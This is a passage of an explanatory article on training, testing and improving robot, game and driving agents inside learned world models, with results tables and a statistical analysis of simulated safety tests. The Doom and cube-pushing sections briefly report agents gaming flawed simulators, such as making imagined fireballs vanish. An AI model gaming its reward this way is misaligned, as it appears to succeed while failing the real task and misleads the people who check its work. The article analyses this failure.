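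But the agents used their programs for prediction, search and checking against past observations in only 5 of the 25 games. In another 7, they used the programs to predict or plan, and in 10 only to interpret what was on the screen. The agents played some of the games where they combined all three uses very efficiently, including one in which the agent completed all eight levels in 24 turns. Those games may also have had the rules that were easiest to write down, and a test of the same agent without a world model would be needed to tell whether the easier rules or the use of the programs explains the efficient play.

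## Training and testing agents on imagined scenarios

A world model can also help an agent that doesn't simulate anything while it acts. Before deployment, engineers can use the model to train a policy, to try different actions at a decision point in a recorded attempt, or to test a finished system in situations too rare or dangerous to test in reality. Because the model replaces the real environment, the agent also practises on the model's mistakes.

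### Practising without fireballs

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game Doom entirely inside a world model. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). A network learned from recordings of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. A small controller then trained only on the network's predictions.

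The network predicts a probability for each possible next state and draws one according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more frequent. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game. The table shows average survival and its standard deviation.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
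|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play survives 210 steps on average, and the best previously reported score was 820. The controller trained at the lowest temperature scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random play in the game. Raising the temperature to 1.15 cut the score in the model by more than half but made the score in the game over five times higher.

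At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never threw a fireball, so any behaviour looked perfect. In early experiments, the agent also found a way of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed, an example of model exploitation. The controller could read the network's internal state, which made such exploits easier to find.

Extra randomness helped because the recordings contained fireballs and the network gave them some probability. The randomness could not have produced a kind of attack that was missing from the recordings. The researchers also needed the real game to find out which temperature worked best. Since they tested the controllers in the unmodified game, the scores measure how well training in the model transfers to the real game, not how well the agent copes with a new situation.

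### Where new information can come from

Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a policy trained this way will usually fail in states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The general objection is that a model can't supply correct experience of dynamics it never learned. One can state it as a chain:

```
true dynamics → recordings → world model → imagined practice → policy
```

Suppose each stage depends on the true dynamics only through the stage before it. A theorem called the data processing inequality then implies that

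```
I(dynamics; policy) ≤ I(dynamics; world model) ≤ I(dynamics; recordings)
```

where I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If every T-shaped block in the recordings weighed the same, even a million imagined pushes would contain no evidence of how a heavier one moves.

The inequality limits information, but practice can still improve an agent's skill. A chess player who knows all the rules still gets better by playing. Similarly, a world model that has learned how walls block movement can generate new mazes, and a policy can practise finding routes through them. Recombination adds no evidence about the dynamics, but it lets the policy use what the model has learned in arrangements nobody recorded. The practice is correct only if the learned rules still hold in those arrangements. In Nam and colleagues' planners, they held much better for free movement than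 for contact.

The other replies to the objection rely on information from outside the chain. Pretraining a model on footage from many robots may give it information about drawers that this robot has never opened. The agent can also act in the real world and add the results to the training data, much as Hansen and Wang did in simulation with their curiosity-driven agent. Outside data help only if they contain the relevant information, and footage of other robots' drawers doesn't show how heavy this robot's block is.

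### Four tasks left out of practice

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy by trial and error inside a video model. The policy turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate".
2. It chooses five actions, the world model generates the resulting frames, and this repeats for up to 40 steps.
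3. The language model GPT-4o looks at the frames and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. After eight attempts from the same start, training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of each adjustment is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, it is about 1.6 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. If all eight fail, the strength is zero and the policy learns nothing, so the method requires a policy that already succeeds sometimes.

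The researchers then tested the policy on a real WidowX robot arm, using four tasks they had left out of the imagined practice. They compared it with the starting policy, which had learned by imitating experts; a version that also imitated successful imagined attempts; and one that practised in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Starting policy | Imitating imagined successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
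|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Eggplant into the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

SIMPLER included copies of these exact tasks, yet the world model produced the better policy on three of the four. The rewards also differed, because the researchers gave partial rewards in SIMPLER, where the starting policy almost never completed most tasks. Imitating successes from the same world model hardly helped (second column), so the benefit came from trial and error and not just from more imagined data.

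The policy had been pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from many robots, and the world model had learned from the same collection. The result therefore supports the reply about broad pretraining less than it first appears to. The world model may have extracted more from those recordings, because it learned what actions lead to, while the policy learned only which actions to take. This makes the experiment better evidence for the value of practice than for the value of new information.

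It also isn't clear how new the four tasks were. The practice tasks included putting an eggplant into a pot, and the test scenes resemble those in the policy's training data. Sharma and colleagues report no real-robot results for the practised tasks, so we can't compute a robustness gain. Practice raised success inside the world model from 58% to 74% on familiar tasks with new starting images. The real-robot average on the left-out tasks rose from 28.5% to 67.5%. The second gain is larger, but scores from a simulator and a robot aren't directly comparable.

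The researchers also used an image editor to add distracting objects to some starting scenes, and they wrote new instructions for others. Both changes slightly improved success on the ordinary tasks, to 78% and 81%. However, the researchers scored these policies only inside the world model. If the model mispredicts how a gripper moves among clutter, the same error affects both training and testing.

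In a last experiment, the policy received the first image of a test scene and practised from there in the world model before acting. The real robot's success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, without any new recordings of the robot moving. Performance on other tasks generally got worse. Sharma and colleagues say that practice won't work if the starting image is too different from the world model's training data, which excludes the most unfamiliar scenes.

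### Learning from near misses

A video model that has seen mostly successful demonstrations tends to show success even when the robot's gripper narrowly misses, so a policy that practises in the model is rewarded for those misses. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training the model on near misses as well as successes. They started with the video model Cosmos-Predict 2, trained it on 35,000 recordings from 23 simulated tasks, and then added roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. They also trained it to predict the reward.

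Given the actions from real attempts, the full model's videos ended in the correct outcome, success or failure, 90% of the time. This fell to 54% when the model was trained without near misses.

The researchers tested their policies on two tasks with a real Franka robot arm. After one round of imagined practice, they recorded the policy's real attempts, retrained the world model on those recordings and ran a second round. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts.

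| Task | Before practice | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

In the first round, the policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model predicted that movement wrongly. The added recordings corrected the model, and the next policy pushed more precisely. The second round started again from the original policy, so longer training can't explain its advantage. Over both tasks, the second-round policy succeeded in 31 of 60 attempts, compared with 23 for the first-round policy and 12 for the original. The difference between the two rounds could be chance, but the improvement over the original policy is much clearer.

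These are gains in general performance. Object positions varied between attempts, but nothing suggests that the test positions lay outside the training range. The only real-robot baseline was the policy before practice, so the results don't show whether imagined practice made better use of the new attempts than simply imitating the successful ones would have.

### Going back to a decision

A world model can restore the moment before a mistake as often as needed, which is impossible when a real robot knocks over a tower of blocks. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this ability to find out which decisions in an attempt mattered.

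The method takes a recorded attempt and returns to one of its intermediate points. The policy proposes different actions from there, and the world model predicts how each continuation would end. The search resembles MuZero's, but it runs only during training. It spends more predictions on promising branches and on actions whose results differ. Each action then receives a label from 1 to 5:

```
value = successful continuations ÷ all continuations tried after this action
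label = 1 + (5 × value ÷ best value among the alternatives), rounded down, at most 5
```

In one example with sliding stones, two of three continuations succeeded after one action, and one of three succeeded after another. The actions' values are therefore 0.67 and 0.33, which give them labels 5 and 3. The policy learns to associate actions with labels, and at deployment the robot uses it to generate actions with label 5. If all the alternatives get the same label, the method discards them because the choice apparently made no difference.

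Strictly, these continuations are interventional predictions because the method doesn't infer the hidden circumstances of the real attempt, although Luo and colleagues call them counterfactual. Kim and colleagues' *Look Back* compares actions under the same luck, whereas Rollback averages over several continuations to reduce the effect of luck. Averaging improved success at removing blocks from a tower, from 59.3% when labels came from single continuations to 69.3% with the full method.

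Training took about eight hours and used one robot and 48 high-end graphics processors. The real robot kept working throughout, and its attempts continually updated the world model. The table shows success rates in per cent on three real tasks, with 90 to 150 attempts per task. In the curling task, the robot plays against a person, and each side slides two stones.

| Training | Removing blocks | Tossing a ball into a bucket | Tabletop curling |
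|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 48.7 | 23.3 | 48.9 |
| Real attempts only (RECAP) | 56.0 | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| Imagined rollouts without going back (RISE) | 58.7 | 28.9 | 52.6 |
| Rollback with a fixed world model | 64.7 | 26.7 | 52.6 |
| Full Rollback | 69.3 | 40.0 | 64.4 |

RISE here is a robot-training method, unrelated to the driving system of the same name. Luo and colleagues reproduced it using Rollback's world model. Chance could almost explain the gap between RISE and Rollback on any one task, but a lead of 11 to 12 points on all three is much harder to explain that way.

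The fourth row is directly relevant to the objection. On ball tossing and curling, search in a fixed world model gained less than two points over training on real attempts. Almost all the improvement required updating the model. As a policy improves, the agent tries actions that weren't in the original demonstrations, and the fixed model predicted their results badly. For example, it moved a curling stone that had already stopped, which changed the score of the imagined match.

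In a test that replayed the recorded actions of 64 curling matches, the fixed model's average pixel error in the last quarter of each rollout was 23.7, and the updated model's was 14.5. The updated model had trained on these matches, so the comparison overstates how much better it would predict new matches.

Rollback also beat the average of three human players on ball tossing (31.5%) and curling (58.4%). But each policy learned a single task, and the tests didn't deliberately change the objects or the surroundings. The results show that imagined practice can improve a robot on the task it trained for, but not that it makes the robot robust.

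### Acting as if nothing had moved

The clearest measured gain under a shift comes from a system that uses imagination during the task. In *Dreaming the Unseen*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) moved objects out of their training area while a robot was working. Their policy and world model share an encoder and learn from the same demonstrations. The system responds when the observed latent state departs too far from the predicted one.

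1. It waits for the object to come to rest, and a separate tracking program measures how far it has moved.
2. The gripper moves by the same distance in the same direction.
3. The policy carries out the subtask using predicted latent states in place of camera images, as if the object were still where it had expected it.
4. The gripper moves back by the same distance, and the system checks whether it can rely on the camera again.

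The world model only has to predict the familiar scene, and the movement of the gripper makes up for the difference between it and the unfamiliar one. This works because grasping a teapot requires the same motions when the teapot is ten centimetres further left. The designers built this knowledge into the procedure.

The baseline was DP3, a policy with the same basic design but no world model. In the displaced condition, it received the same tracking and gripper movement but still acted on the camera images.

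| Test | Familiar positions, DP3 → with imagination | Displaced objects, DP3 → with imagination | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 tasks | 92.3% → 93.0% | 23.9% → 73.8% | +49 points |
| Real Franka arm, 3 tasks | 93.3% → 90.0% | 3.3% → 83.3% | +83 points |

The real-robot tests had only 30 attempts per condition, but the difference between one success and 25 is far too large to be luck. Training the policy together with a world model wasn't enough. Without tracking and imagination, the new policy succeeded in 1.3% of the displaced cases in simulation.

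A simpler remedy might work just as well. Once the tracker has measured the displacement, one could shift the object back by that amount in the camera data and give the corrected data to DP3. Hu and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the result doesn't show that the robot needed a world model.

The system also handles only a narrow kind of novelty. A heavier teapot would behave differently from the imagined one, and the policy would ignore the images that could reveal the difference. The researchers say the task must begin in familiar conditions and that the system struggles with a slipping gripper or several disturbances in a row.

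### Driving scenes no fleet has recorded

Generated scenarios are useful to self-driving companies because some dangerous events are so rare that even a large fleet may never record one. Waymo and Huawei both generate traffic scenarios. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, Genie 3, to simulate events its fleet had never encountered. Waymo's approach relies on Genie 3's broad pretraining, which can supply information missing from the fleet's own recordings. However, the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, so it doesn't establish how accurate the generated events are.

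Testing requires less of a world model than planning does in one respect, because the model doesn't have to predict how likely a situation is or what would probably happen in it. For example, engineers testing a driving system can generate one elephant on the road that stands still, one that wanders off and one that charges. If the car handles all three safely, it doesn't matter which is typical.

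But the generated scene must still respond correctly to what the car does. If a horn makes real elephants charge but generated ones retreat, a driving system that sounds its horn will pass the test and cause an accident on the road. The model is unlikely to have learned how elephants react to a horn from general video.

A driving policy trained on imagined scenes in which elephants always retreat may learn to rely on them retreating. It would then be worse prepared for a real elephant than a policy that stops for any large obstacle.

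### What a pass in simulation shows

Suppose a driving system completes 1,000 independent simulated encounters with elephants without a failure. Statistically, this gives 95% confidence that its failure rate in the simulator is below about 0.3%. The failure rate on a real road has a different limit:

```
real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + D
```

Here D is the most that the probability of any set of outcomes differs between the simulator and reality when the same system is driving.

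| Simulated runs without a failure | D | Upper limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 20.0% |

More runs reduce only the first term. When the simulator is operating outside its training data, D may be large, and nobody has the recordings of the event needed to measure it. The real failure rate may still be low, but the simulated passes can't establish that.

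Robot experiments give some idea of how reliable such verdicts are on familiar tasks. Liu and colleagues found that their model's predicted rewards matched real outcomes in 94% of samples for placing the cup but only 78% for pushing the cube. Luo and colleagues replayed each of eight failed block-removal attempts five times, and their reward model correctly classified all 40 replays as unsuccessful. Neither test measured how often the verdicts would be right for an unfamiliar object.

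A simulated failure is often more useful than a pass because an engineer can watch it and judge whether the events are possible. If the car drives into an elephant that is standing still, the system probably has a real fault, but the engineer can discard a run in which the elephant appears from nowhere. A pass is harder to check because the simulation may have left out something that should have happened, like the missing fireballs in Doom.

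Passing a test is the weakest evidence when the test runs in the simulator that trained the policy. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller trained at the lowest temperature survived 2,086 of 2,100 steps in its own simulator, so it would have passed almost any test there. A second simulator built from different data would provide a stricter test. Engineers could also put a life-sized model elephant on a closed track and compare the car's behaviour with the simulator's prediction for the same scene. That would show whether the car detects such an obstacle and brakes in time, but not how a live elephant reacts.
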